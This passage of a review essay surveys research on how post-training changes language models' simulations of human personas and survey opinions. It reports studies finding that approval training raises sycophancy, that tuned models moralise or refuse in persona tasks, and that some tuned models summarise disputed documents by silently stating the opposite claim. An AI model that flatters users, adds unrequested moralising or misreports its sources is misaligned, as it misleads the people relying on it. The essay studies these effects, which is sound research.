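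Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already tuned model, with no further training. The second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was trained with a version of DPO that also learnt a short numerical code for each participant from that person's ratings. The fourth had no extra training, only a written description of the participant in its prompt, and for some participants it was a larger Llama model. Participants picked the best of the four opening replies, continued the conversations, and then rated each model from 0 to 100.

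| Model | Share of trials in which participants chose its opening reply | Rating compared with unmodified Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on approval thus raised approval, even after two years. To see what had changed in the replies, Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade them on scales of 1 to 10. Training had raised sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking, in which the model behaves like a friend, by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for sycophancy, and 1.1 higher for relationship-seeking.

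Multiplying the size of each change by its reward gives rough contributions of 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. On this estimate, participants cared more about getting a specific answer than about being flattered, but flattery still raised ratings. The trained models' opening replies were also 71 characters longer on average, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the reply. Adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of training on pooled ratings, but the model with personal codes kept a significant lead over unmodified Llama.

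Participants rewarded agreement even though they knew their own views. They might judge a portrayal of themselves differently, because these models were addressing them rather than speaking as them. For example, a farmer who enjoys a flattering assistant might object to a simulated farmer who flatters everybody.

The narrow gap between the two trained models may matter more for personas. Learning each person's own preferences added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to the score from pooled ratings. If people mostly reward the same things, approval will mostly teach a model their shared taste, whereas a good persona depends on how people differ. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that the pooled model may already pick up individual differences from the topics people raise. Participants in the original study also supplied only about 46 ratings each on average, so more data per person might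 widen the gap.

Participants were more consistent in what they said they wanted than in how they scored replies. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when they ranked and rated the same four conversations in one sitting, the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time.

### Real participants and their simulated doubles

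Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a model could rate in the participants' place. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, stated preferences and description of personal values, and told it to act as that person. When it read the participant's own conversations, it picked the participant's favourite of the four models in 40% of trials. When it held the conversations itself, the figure was 32%. Guessing would give 25%, and a reasonable ceiling is 69%, the rate at which participants agreed with themselves.

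The averages across all trials matched far better. The four models' popularity with simulated participants correlated at 0.98 or more with their popularity with real ones, but this is not a demanding test with only four models to rank.

The grader also rated the simulated participants as more sycophantic than the real ones (3.4 against 1.2 on a ten-point scale) and less natural (2.3 against 7.3). They repeated details of their profiles that real people left unsaid. They also differed less from one another and favoured stock policy debates such as universal basic income. Only real participants raised subjects such as abortion and British immigration. The researchers attribute some of this difference to safety training, but they did not test a base model alongside GPT-4o, so the experiment cannot show whether post-training was responsible.

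In *PERSONA*, GPT-4 agreed well with people who were imitating someone, whereas here a later model from the same family agreed rather poorly with people who were judging as themselves. Much of the difference could arise because ranking four conversations is harder than spotting a tailored answer. But the same pattern would appear if the models and the imitators shared an inaccurate picture of what such people are like.

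### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares raters' scores for a persona with the real person's or group's answers. The raters in *EMPA* and *PERSONA* played invented characters, and all the profiles that Lazik and colleagues used were fictional. Kirk and colleagues had real people to compare with, but did not ask anyone how convincing the simulated participants were.

In *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 articles on design personas and found that 45% reported no evaluation. The 44 that did most often evaluated the quality of the description, including whether it seemed credible and consistent. In some articles, the same model both wrote the personas and judged them.

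The missing experiment is not hard to design. Researchers could take a question that a group has already answered in a survey, have several models answer it as members of the group, and ask raters from inside and outside the group to score the answers. The researchers could then check whether the models with the highest scores also came closest to the survey results.

Raters should see batches of answers as well as single answers. If 55% of a group says yes to a question, a batch of 20 accurate answers will contain about 11 yeses, usually between 9 and 13. Twenty yeses would occur by chance only about six times in a million, so anyone who knew that the group was divided would see the problem at once. Members of the group might misjudge how divided it is, so accuracy has to be judged against the survey rather than by their approval. If both members and strangers gave high marks to batches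 that the survey contradicted, this would show that the critics are right about raters, without anyone having to train a model on the scores.

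## Base and tuned models compared on the same people

The most direct way to see how post-training changes a model's portrayals is to ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions, then compare their answers with real people's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it.

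The researchers used a method that many others later adopted. They showed a model a question with lettered answers, recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next word, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1, so a single prompt gave a distribution over the answers. They compared this with the human distribution using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step off and one that always answers "not at all" is three steps off, although the total variation distance is 1 in both cases. The researchers converted the distance into a score on which 1 is a perfect match.

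OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 on matching the answers of very conservative Americans and 0.768 on matching those of very liberal ones. text-davinci-003, which was tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, matched both groups less well, at 0.661 and 0.711, and the drop was larger for conservatives. Its answers to some questions were also nearly unanimous, with more than 99% approving of Joe Biden. An earlier tuned model, text-davinci-002, scored much closer to davinci, at 0.734 and 0.761.

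Those scores come from prompts that named no persona. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as members of a group, most models' answers moved only modestly closer to that group's, and the groups that the models had matched poorly without a persona prompt were still matched poorly. The base and tuned models were only loosely paired, because the companies disclosed little about training. AI21's j1-grande, supposedly a base model, may also have had some tuning.

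### Models that answer almost evenly

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that this method can make a model look more representative than it is. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers, the base models spread their probability almost evenly on every question. People's answers are distributed differently from question to question. They divide about equally when asked their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

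In total variation distance, a model that splits 50/50 on every question is 0.05 from a group that splits 55/45 and 0.40 from a group that splits 90/10. It would seem to represent the first group well, even if its training had taught it nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explained which groups the models appeared to match, both in the census data and in surveys that earlier researchers had used. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the answers were shuffled, but shuffling only removes a model's preference for a particular answer letter.

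Tuned models spread their answers less evenly than base models did, but tuning tended to bring the answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. A base model can therefore score better than its tuned version on a divisive question just by spreading its answers, so any comparison of the two needs a baseline that gives every answer equal probability.

### Whether a model will voice the persona's opinion

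Survey answers given as letters can also hide a more basic failure, in which the model doesn't speak for the persona at all. Lyman and colleagues tested for this with the base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt gave a persona an identity and an attitude, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and stopped just before the persona gave an opinion of the other group. The 450 combinations covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party, with favourite colour as a harmless control. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications agreed well with those of human coders.

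Given the same text to complete, the tuned models moralised in about 40% of replies and the base models in about 1%. One tuned model praised the persona for appreciating Asian people, then warned against reducing a group to a single statement. The format was partly responsible, because a tuned model treats the unfinished sentence as a message from a user. The researchers therefore told the tuned models to complete the sentence "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant". Almost a quarter of the replies still contained an assistant's commentary, and refusals became more common.

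Even with that instruction, the tuned models' replies fit the persona's stated attitude almost 20 percentage points less often than the base models' replies, which fit nearly 80% of the time. Most of the gap came from personas who disliked somebody. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models'. When the same personas were asked for an opinion of cargo shorts, the gaps were much smaller, and the tuned models were slightly more likely to offer an opinion.

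So far this looks like an effect of training against offensive content, but the control group complicates that explanation. Some of the largest gaps between base and tuned models in willingness to give an opinion were for groups such as people whose favourite colour was orange, and there was almost no gap for Republicans and Democrats. The tuned models may have avoided generalising about any group for which the training text contained no ready-made opinion, though the experiment did not test that.

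The prompts in the first study dictated the attitude, so it could test whether a model would adopt an assigned persona but not whether that persona was accurate. For the second study, Lyman and colleagues used the 1,322 Americans whose four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans Argyle and colleagues had already studied. They prompted every model to respond as each of these people, once for each party. Refusals had been common in the first study but fell below 0.1% for both base and tuned models.

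The tuned models' lists were less likely than the base models' lists to mention social groups, which brought them closer to the human lists. They were also less extreme, but the human lists were more like the base models' in this respect. The base models' lists were too negative, and the tuned models' were too positive. The persona's own party was easier to guess from the tuned models' lists, and in most cases the rate of correct guesses was closer to the rate for real respondents. Real respondents and the base models both used harsher words about Republicans than about Democrats, and tuning removed much of that difference from the models' lists.

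Neither kind won outright, because the base models were wrong in several directions to begin with. A push towards mildness helps where the base model is too harsh and hurts where it was about right. The tuned models were also easier to use. Most of the base models carried on writing after the fourth word, and one invented further facts about the respondent. (Gemma 2 9B usually stopped after a single word in both versions, so the researchers left it out.)

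### Questions on which people agree or divide

With only six models and one topic, it is hard to tell when tuning will help. Hu and colleagues built SimBench from 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. They score a model against an even guess:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

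Here TVD is the total variation distance, $P$ is the group's distribution of answers, $Q$ is the model's, and $U$ gives every answer an equal share. A perfect match scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. Of 45 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned model, scored highest at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 as a base model and 16.6 after tuning.

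For 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the researchers sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people spread evenly over all the answers. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so a 60/40 split is well within the range where tuning tends to lower the score.

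The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over 25 bins of questions, so it is weak evidence of how predictable the effect is for a single question. The scoring formula also exaggerates the pattern. A model that is off by 0.10 scores 80 if the group is unanimous but −100 if the group splits 55/45, because a 50/50 guess is then off by only 0.05.

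Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by running a regression on the unscaled distances. As human disagreement rose, base models came closer to the human answers and tuned models moved further away. Base models would come closer even if they only guessed evenly among the answers, for the reason Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave. But such guessing cannot explain why the tuned models got worse, so their difficulty with divided groups appears to be real.

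Hu and colleagues then estimated how much of tuning's effect came from lost variety. On average, tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with 15.6 more points, so the lost variety accounted for a drop of 1.74 points (calculated before rounding). Tuning's other effects added 6.46 points, which the researchers attributed to better handling of instructions and personas. The net gain was 4.72 points.

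But the researchers also questioned the base and tuned models differently. They read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had, and asked the tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer. This was reasonable, because tuned models did much worse when read by letter probabilities, often scoring far below zero. Still, the gain of 6.46 points must include any gain from the change of question. The loss of 1.74 points probably underestimates the loss for personas, because a model that states percentages can describe a divided group in a single reply, whereas a model that plays one member after another has to vary its answers.

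### Emulation and estimation

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the two tasks separately on the same models. In emulation, a model answered each question 100 times as one member of the public, in its own words and without seeing the options, and another language model matched each reply to an option. In estimation, the model directly stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The test used 59 economic questions from Pew, each with four answers, and covered the whole public and six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. Guessing 25% for every option would have given an average of 0.271.

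| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

In emulation, every base model came much closer to the public than its tuned version did. In estimation, the tuned version did better in the two larger pairs, and the two 7B models performed almost equally. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about simulated opinion partly because they have mixed up these tasks.

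The table supports them. Santurkar and colleagues measured both kinds of model by the probabilities of answer letters, which is closer to emulation, and the base models did better. Hu and colleagues in effect compared base models' emulation with tuned models' estimation. The same comparison in the table favours the tuned model for Qwen3 (0.213 against 0.263) and for the larger Olmo (0.185 against 0.274), but the base model for the smaller Olmo (0.248 against 0.285). SimBench shows a similar reversal among small models such as OLMo 2 7B, which scored 2.6 as a base model and −21.4 after tuning. The difference between the tasks also fits Jang and colleagues' finding that tuned models could not sample from distributions they could describe.

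The base models had modest success at emulation. They beat an even guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which means that their wrong answers were usually next to the right one. The judging model discarded between 13% and 21% of their output as unusable.

The tuned models' answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, by one measure, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words. This happened even though the researchers had raised a sampling setting to encourage variety.

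Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distances between the six groups' answers. In the base models, these distances averaged about 70% of the real ones, while in the tuned models they were about twice the real ones. The order of the distances was also more accurate in the base models, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 in the tuned models.

Both distortions may have simple explanations. If a base model ignored the persona in 30% of its answers and drew those answers from the same mixture for every group, all differences between groups would shrink by 30%. A tuned model that gives only each group's most common answer can instead exaggerate differences. Two divided groups with different majorities would look completely opposed, even if the model is right about which answer is more common in each.

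Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that tuning may improve estimation and damage emulation because post-training settles a model into the character of a helpful assistant. The assistant can answer a factual question about Democrats from what the model learnt, but when somebody asks for a Democrat, the model plays an assistant playing a Democrat, and its answers become less varied. The researchers acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all output less varied and no character is involved. They did not test one explanation against the other.

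### Choices in games and psychology experiments

People may behave differently when something depends on their choice than when they answer a survey. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round. The researchers gave a model the record of the game so far and read off the probability it gave to each possible move.

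The researchers scored each model by the correlation between those probabilities and what people did. To score well, a model has to give higher probabilities when people accepted than when they refused, so an even guess every time cannot do well. The base model won 213 of the 235 comparisons that met the researchers' quality checks. Telling the models to decide as a selfish, emotional or fair-minded player barely changed the result in the two games where the researchers tried it.

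The tuned models, however, were better at predicting first-round decisions, before the players had any history with each other. The tuned model also predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs on games with only one round, and in 62 of 90 pairs on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches a model how people ought to behave, which predicts their behavior well until they start to bluff and retaliate. They attribute this to raters, who approve of cooperative and fair answers.

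The one-round games fit that explanation poorly. In those games, the tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone (0.41, against 0.28 for the base models). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater who favors cooperation would be unlikely to reward. Training on mathematics and other problems with a correct answer might equally lead a model to textbook solutions. Shapira and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not separate the effects of this training from those of training on human approval.

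*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, on tasks ranging from memory and risky choices to judging whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. A model reads a transcript and predicts each response in turn. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participant's actual response, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large error.

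Tuned models made larger errors than their base models in almost every comparison, but the differences were small. For models tuned to follow instructions, the average effect size (Cohen's $d$) was 0.11, meaning that the average errors differed by 0.11 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If the errors followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen error by the tuned model would be larger than one by the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

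In successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, the gap between base and tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Binz and colleagues also found that tuned models predicted the right response less often. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, because it raises the probability of a model's top prediction without changing which response that is.

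They also tested whether a persona improves prediction. They placed a short interview before the transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, when available. The effect ranged from $d = -0.02$ to $d = 0.02$ across base and tuned models. It stayed negligible in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. But this is a hard test for a persona prompt, because the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which may reveal more about that person than a nationality does. In a survey simulation, the model usually has only the profile.

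### Limits of the comparison

There may be no prompt that is fair to both base and tuned models. Base models need a text to continue and tuned models expect an instruction, so the same wording puts one of them at a disadvantage, but different wordings make it harder to isolate the effect of tuning. Grief-Albert and colleagues had their base models continue an interview in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat". They instructed their tuned models to generate "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which is close to asking for the typical answer. For the public as a whole, they asked the tuned models for the full range of American opinion. The tuned Qwen3 was still off by 0.447, compared with 0.237 for its base model, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

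Two of the studies gave base and tuned models the same prompts, and the base models still did better. When Shapira and colleagues used the same plain text for both, the base models' lead fell from nearly 10:1 to 5:1. Binz and colleagues used the same bare transcripts for both throughout, which suited the tuned models better than their usual chat format. But some of the base models' success depended on careful formatting. In the games, they did well when the prompt ended in a half-finished line of computer code that only a decision could complete. With looser endings, the total probability they assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

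The strongest models are missing from all of these comparisons because their developers have not released the base versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest estimation error in the test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, at 0.142, but nobody outside Anthropic can test its base model. Trends among open models are mixed. The base models' lead grew with size in the repeated games and with each generation of Qwen in the psychology experiments. In SimBench, tuned models gained more from size than base models did, although they were estimating percentages.

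Comparing two finished models cannot show which part of post-training made the difference. Binz and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images, so the loss is not limited to training that teaches a model to please its users. Training on approval may still contribute, since a reasoning model may also have learnt from raters' preferences at some point. Further training does not always cause the loss. Centaur, a base model trained further on records of human choices, predicted the results of new experiments better than it had before.

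## Experiments that vary the training

To find out whether approval causes these losses, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed. Several teams did this in 2026. None trained a model on human judgements of personas and then compared it with real people, so each experiment answers only part of the question.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values, such as putting personal choice first or putting the group first. The questions cover six pairs of opposite values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each of the 12 values. They did this by imitation with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, by DPO with GPT-4.1 mini, and by RLHF with Llama 3.1.

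For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the others. They tested each copy repeatedly during training. A neutral prompt showed which action the model chose by default. Another prompt described one pole and told the model to answer accordingly. This measured steerability, which is how well a model adopts a perspective when told to. A question counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction for both poles, so a model that always gave the trained answer would score zero even though it followed half of its instructions.

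Under imitation, the models' default answers shifted to the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift extended to work and family, which the training had left out, and to answers in the models' own words. The models started out highly steerable towards either pole, but as training continued they increasingly chose the trained side, whichever side the prompt requested. After the same number of training steps, DPO and RLHF models were also harder to steer if the KL penalty was weaker (a smaller $\beta$). Steerability therefore fell as training pressure grew, as the argument about approval predicts.

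A model can fail this test because it cannot tell which action fits the requested view, or because it can tell but chooses the other action. To separate these failures, Dierking and colleagues described one pole and asked the model only which of the two actions expressed it. Recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller set of questions, the model identified the right action but did not choose it when told to take that side, so refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

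To try to reverse these losses, the researchers then took the Llama models from the end of the imitation runs and briefly trained them on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability, which had both been near zero, rose above 90% on the test questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the researchers caution that some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks.

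The models recovered so quickly that training probably hadn't erased what they knew about the other view. They may instead have learnt to pick the trained side whenever they saw two options, which would make them fail the recognition test even if they still knew the other view. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, which supports this explanation. But further training weakened that ability too, so a habit of picking one option cannot explain all the results.

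It is unclear how much of this is due to approval. Imitation produced both effects without any comparison between answers, and the DPO and RLHF runs used no human raters. The researchers labelled the answer from the chosen side as better on every question, except in some RLHF runs where they deliberately flipped a share of the labels. Real raters disagree with one another and judge many other qualities at the same time. Dierking and colleagues made the signal one-sided on purpose and write that they did not intend it to represent the training of commercial models. (They also propose a training objective that holds a model to a chosen mix of views.) Their experiment shows that consistently one-sided training, whether on examples or preferences, can make a model worse at voicing the other side, but not whether raters' choices are one-sided enough to do the same.

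### The stage at which variety disappears

Another approach is to follow one family of models through its actual post-training. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, released a copy from each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these copies, all with about 7 billion parameters. Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested topics. The main measure of variety was the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers, calculated with a separate language model.

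Olmo 3 has three lines of post-training. Think learns to reason step by step before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers can be checked. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
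| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as a line that collapses at DPO. Instruct did lose much more variety than Think at that stage, but on average it lost even more at imitation than at DPO. They attribute the difference between the lines to the data. Think imitated about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources.

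The order of the stages complicates the comparison. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, not from the base model, so this stage recovered 24 points. DPO may have reduced Think's variety only slightly because there was little left to lose. Measuring the effect of DPO alone would require applying it directly to the base model. Some of the preference data also came from GPT models acting as judges, so even Instruct's 23-point loss doesn't measure the effect of human approval.

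Still, the results count against attributing the loss of variety to approval alone. Think had lost more than half of the base model's variety before it was trained on any preference pairs. This fits the earlier point that imitation can narrow a model when its training data contain only one answer to each prompt.

The models mostly lost variety in meaning. When they wrote stories, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If raters' preference for familiar text were the main cause, we would expect the wording to become more uniform too.

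Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems, where the base model had made many different mistakes, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Survey answers are not wrong in the way a program can be, so if 40% of a group gives the less common answer, a simulation of that group needs to include it.

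None of these prompts asked for a persona. The closest task used prompts from the PRISM dataset, many of them about values and controversial subjects. On these prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety, but its answers still contradicted one another. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less, so the range of positions it took may also have narrowed.

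### Rewards that involve no raters

If training on approval were the only problem, training on checkable answers should not affect personas. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PerMix-RLVR* with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a tuned model. They trained copies of it on the same school mathematics problems in different ways, then measured how consistently each copy stayed in character on PersonaGym, a role-playing test.

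| Further training on mathematics | Persona consistency |
|---|---|
| None | 3.19 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 2.53 |
| Imitation, with personas in the prompts and solutions rewritten to suit them | 3.31 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 3.06 |
| Rewards for correct answers, with personas in the prompts | 3.41 |

Training with rewards for correct answers lowered consistency by about 4%, and training by imitation lowered it by about 21%. Neither method used raters. So heavy training on something else can weaken a persona, even if it never rewards the wrong portrayal.

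Oh and colleagues explain the effect of the rewards as a filter on style. Suppose that a model can answer in several styles, and let $\mu(s)$ be the chance that it gets a problem right when it writes in style $s$. Under the same KL penalty as before, the best attainable model uses each style in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\Big[1 + \big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)\,\mu(s)\Big]$$

Training shifts the model toward styles in which it is more often right. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the model is right 90% of the time when it writes like a tutor and 60% of the time when it writes like a carpenter. Training then multiplies the odds of the tutor's style relative to the carpenter's by about 1.5.

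This filter is much weaker than the one approval applies. The average rewards for the two styles differ by 0.3. If a reward model scored every answer in the tutor's style 0.3 higher than every answer in the carpenter's, the odds of the tutor's style over the carpenter's would rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Checkable rewards have a smaller effect because a correct answer earns the same reward in either style, so the carpenter's style becomes less likely only in proportion to his mistakes. This may partly explain why consistency fell so little here and why RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety.

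Rewarding correct answers strongly suppresses only styles that almost never produce one. It would nearly eliminate a realistic five-year-old persona that always gets the algebra wrong. Oh and colleagues found a possible case of this among released models. They told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 32B to solve mathematics problems as a kindergartener. Qwen had been trained on checkable answers. A language model judged Llama's answers more childlike in 50% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33%. But the two models differ in size, developer and almost everything else, so this is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

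The last row of the table is the most informative. Oh and colleagues gave the model a random persona with each problem and still rewarded only the correct answer. Consistency rose above its starting level, although no part of the reward depended on staying in character. The earlier drop therefore seems to have come from practising without personas, and not from checkable rewards as such. (PersonaGym measures whether a model keeps up a role, which is no guarantee that a real carpenter would say the same things.)

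### Views that raters would disapprove of

The argument about approval also predicts that views raters dislike will become rarer or milder. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a closely related task, in which a model has to report a claim that contradicts what it has learnt. They wrote 940 documents in the style of official reports on large studies, each in two versions that differed only in the main claim. In one version the claim agreed with what models generally hold to be true, and in the other it contradicted this. The models summarised both versions. A summary counted as faithful if it repeated the claim, even with a separate disclaimer. The researchers measured how much less often the models were faithful to the claims they would dispute.

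All 22 models had such a gap, from 4 to 32 percentage points. In Tülu 3 8B, it grew from 6 points after imitation to 26 after DPO, and in the 70B version it grew from 4 to 31. In a smaller Olmo 3 model, it grew from 5 to 11. When the researchers carried out the training themselves, imitation added 10 points and DPO another 12, a more even split. Preference training thus mattered more for this gap than for Olmo's variety.

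On documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims, Tülu 3 70B's summaries were faithful 91% of the time before DPO and 36% afterwards. Summaries that merely hedged the claim rose from 2% to 5%, while those that stated the opposite of the document, with no sign of the change, rose from 6% to 47%. A persona with the same habit would hold the opposite of an unpopular opinion rather than a milder version of it.

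To test whether safety training makes models correct their sources, Zahraei and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu 3's data, with and without the safety examples. Removing those examples made the model more faithful to unsafe claims, by 2.2 points after imitation and 7.5 after DPO. Across all kinds of document, however, the gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 points to 20.2. Safety data therefore explains some of the rewriting of dangerous or prejudiced claims, but very little of the general tendency to correct a source.

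The researchers also used Tülu 3's reward model to score faithful and unfaithful responses to the same documents. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion and 78.6% of pairs on safety topics. Another way of pairing the responses gave a conflicting result. The reward usually favoured accuracy, so the simplest version of the critics' charge, that it favours an acceptable distortion over an accurate report, is mostly wrong in this case. However, it favoured accuracy least reliably on the topics where the models rewrote most.

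The strongest evidence that the preference data causes a good part of the gap comes from changing that data. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that a faithful summary of a disputed claim was marked as the better answer, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, so changing which answers are marked as better can remove about half of it. As the researchers note, this does not show that DPO is worse than other methods, since a different method might learn the same thing from the same pairs.

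These results all concern summaries, and portraying a persona is a different task. If the pattern carries over, the risk of inaccuracy depends on the kind of view the persona holds. On political, moral and historical questions with no settled answer, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time when simply asked for a summary. Post-training should then distort a persona who wants lower taxes less than one who believes a debunked claim about vaccines.

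Fictional villains are a more direct test because hardly anybody approves of their conduct. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading tuned models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model deducted points whenever a portrayal departed from the character's traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good people and egoists, with only a small further drop for villains.

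The villains changed in other ways besides becoming nicer. In one scene, two scheming rulers in a fantasy novel try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats until one started shoving, while GLM-4.6, the model with the best score for villains, had them keep trying to outwit each other. Yi and colleagues think safety training may discourage deceit more than open aggression, which would make scheming characters openly aggressive instead.

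A simpler explanation is that schemers are hard to write. Yi and colleagues could not rule this out because they tested no base models. Their scores for individual traits don't rule it out either. The judge took about as many points off moral paragons described as loyal (3.43) as off egoists described as manipulative (3.42), though loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. Lyman and colleagues still provide better evidence that post-training softens what personas say. In their comparison, tuned models voiced much less dislike than their base versions did.

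### An Assistant that plays the persona

In the explanations so far, post-training changes which answers are likely. In a rival account, it creates a character that then plays all the others. Grief-Albert and colleagues had this account in mind when they suggested that a tuned model plays an assistant playing a Democrat.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, proposes the general theory that a base model learns to imitate the many people and characters in its training text, and that post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. The paper also considers whether another character might be playing the Assistant. Such an actor is faithful if it keeps its own aims from distorting the performance. The same distinction applies when the Assistant plays a dairy farmer. If the Assistant is faithful, the farmer comes out as the model would have written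 him anyway, but otherwise he may come out polite, balanced and keen to help.

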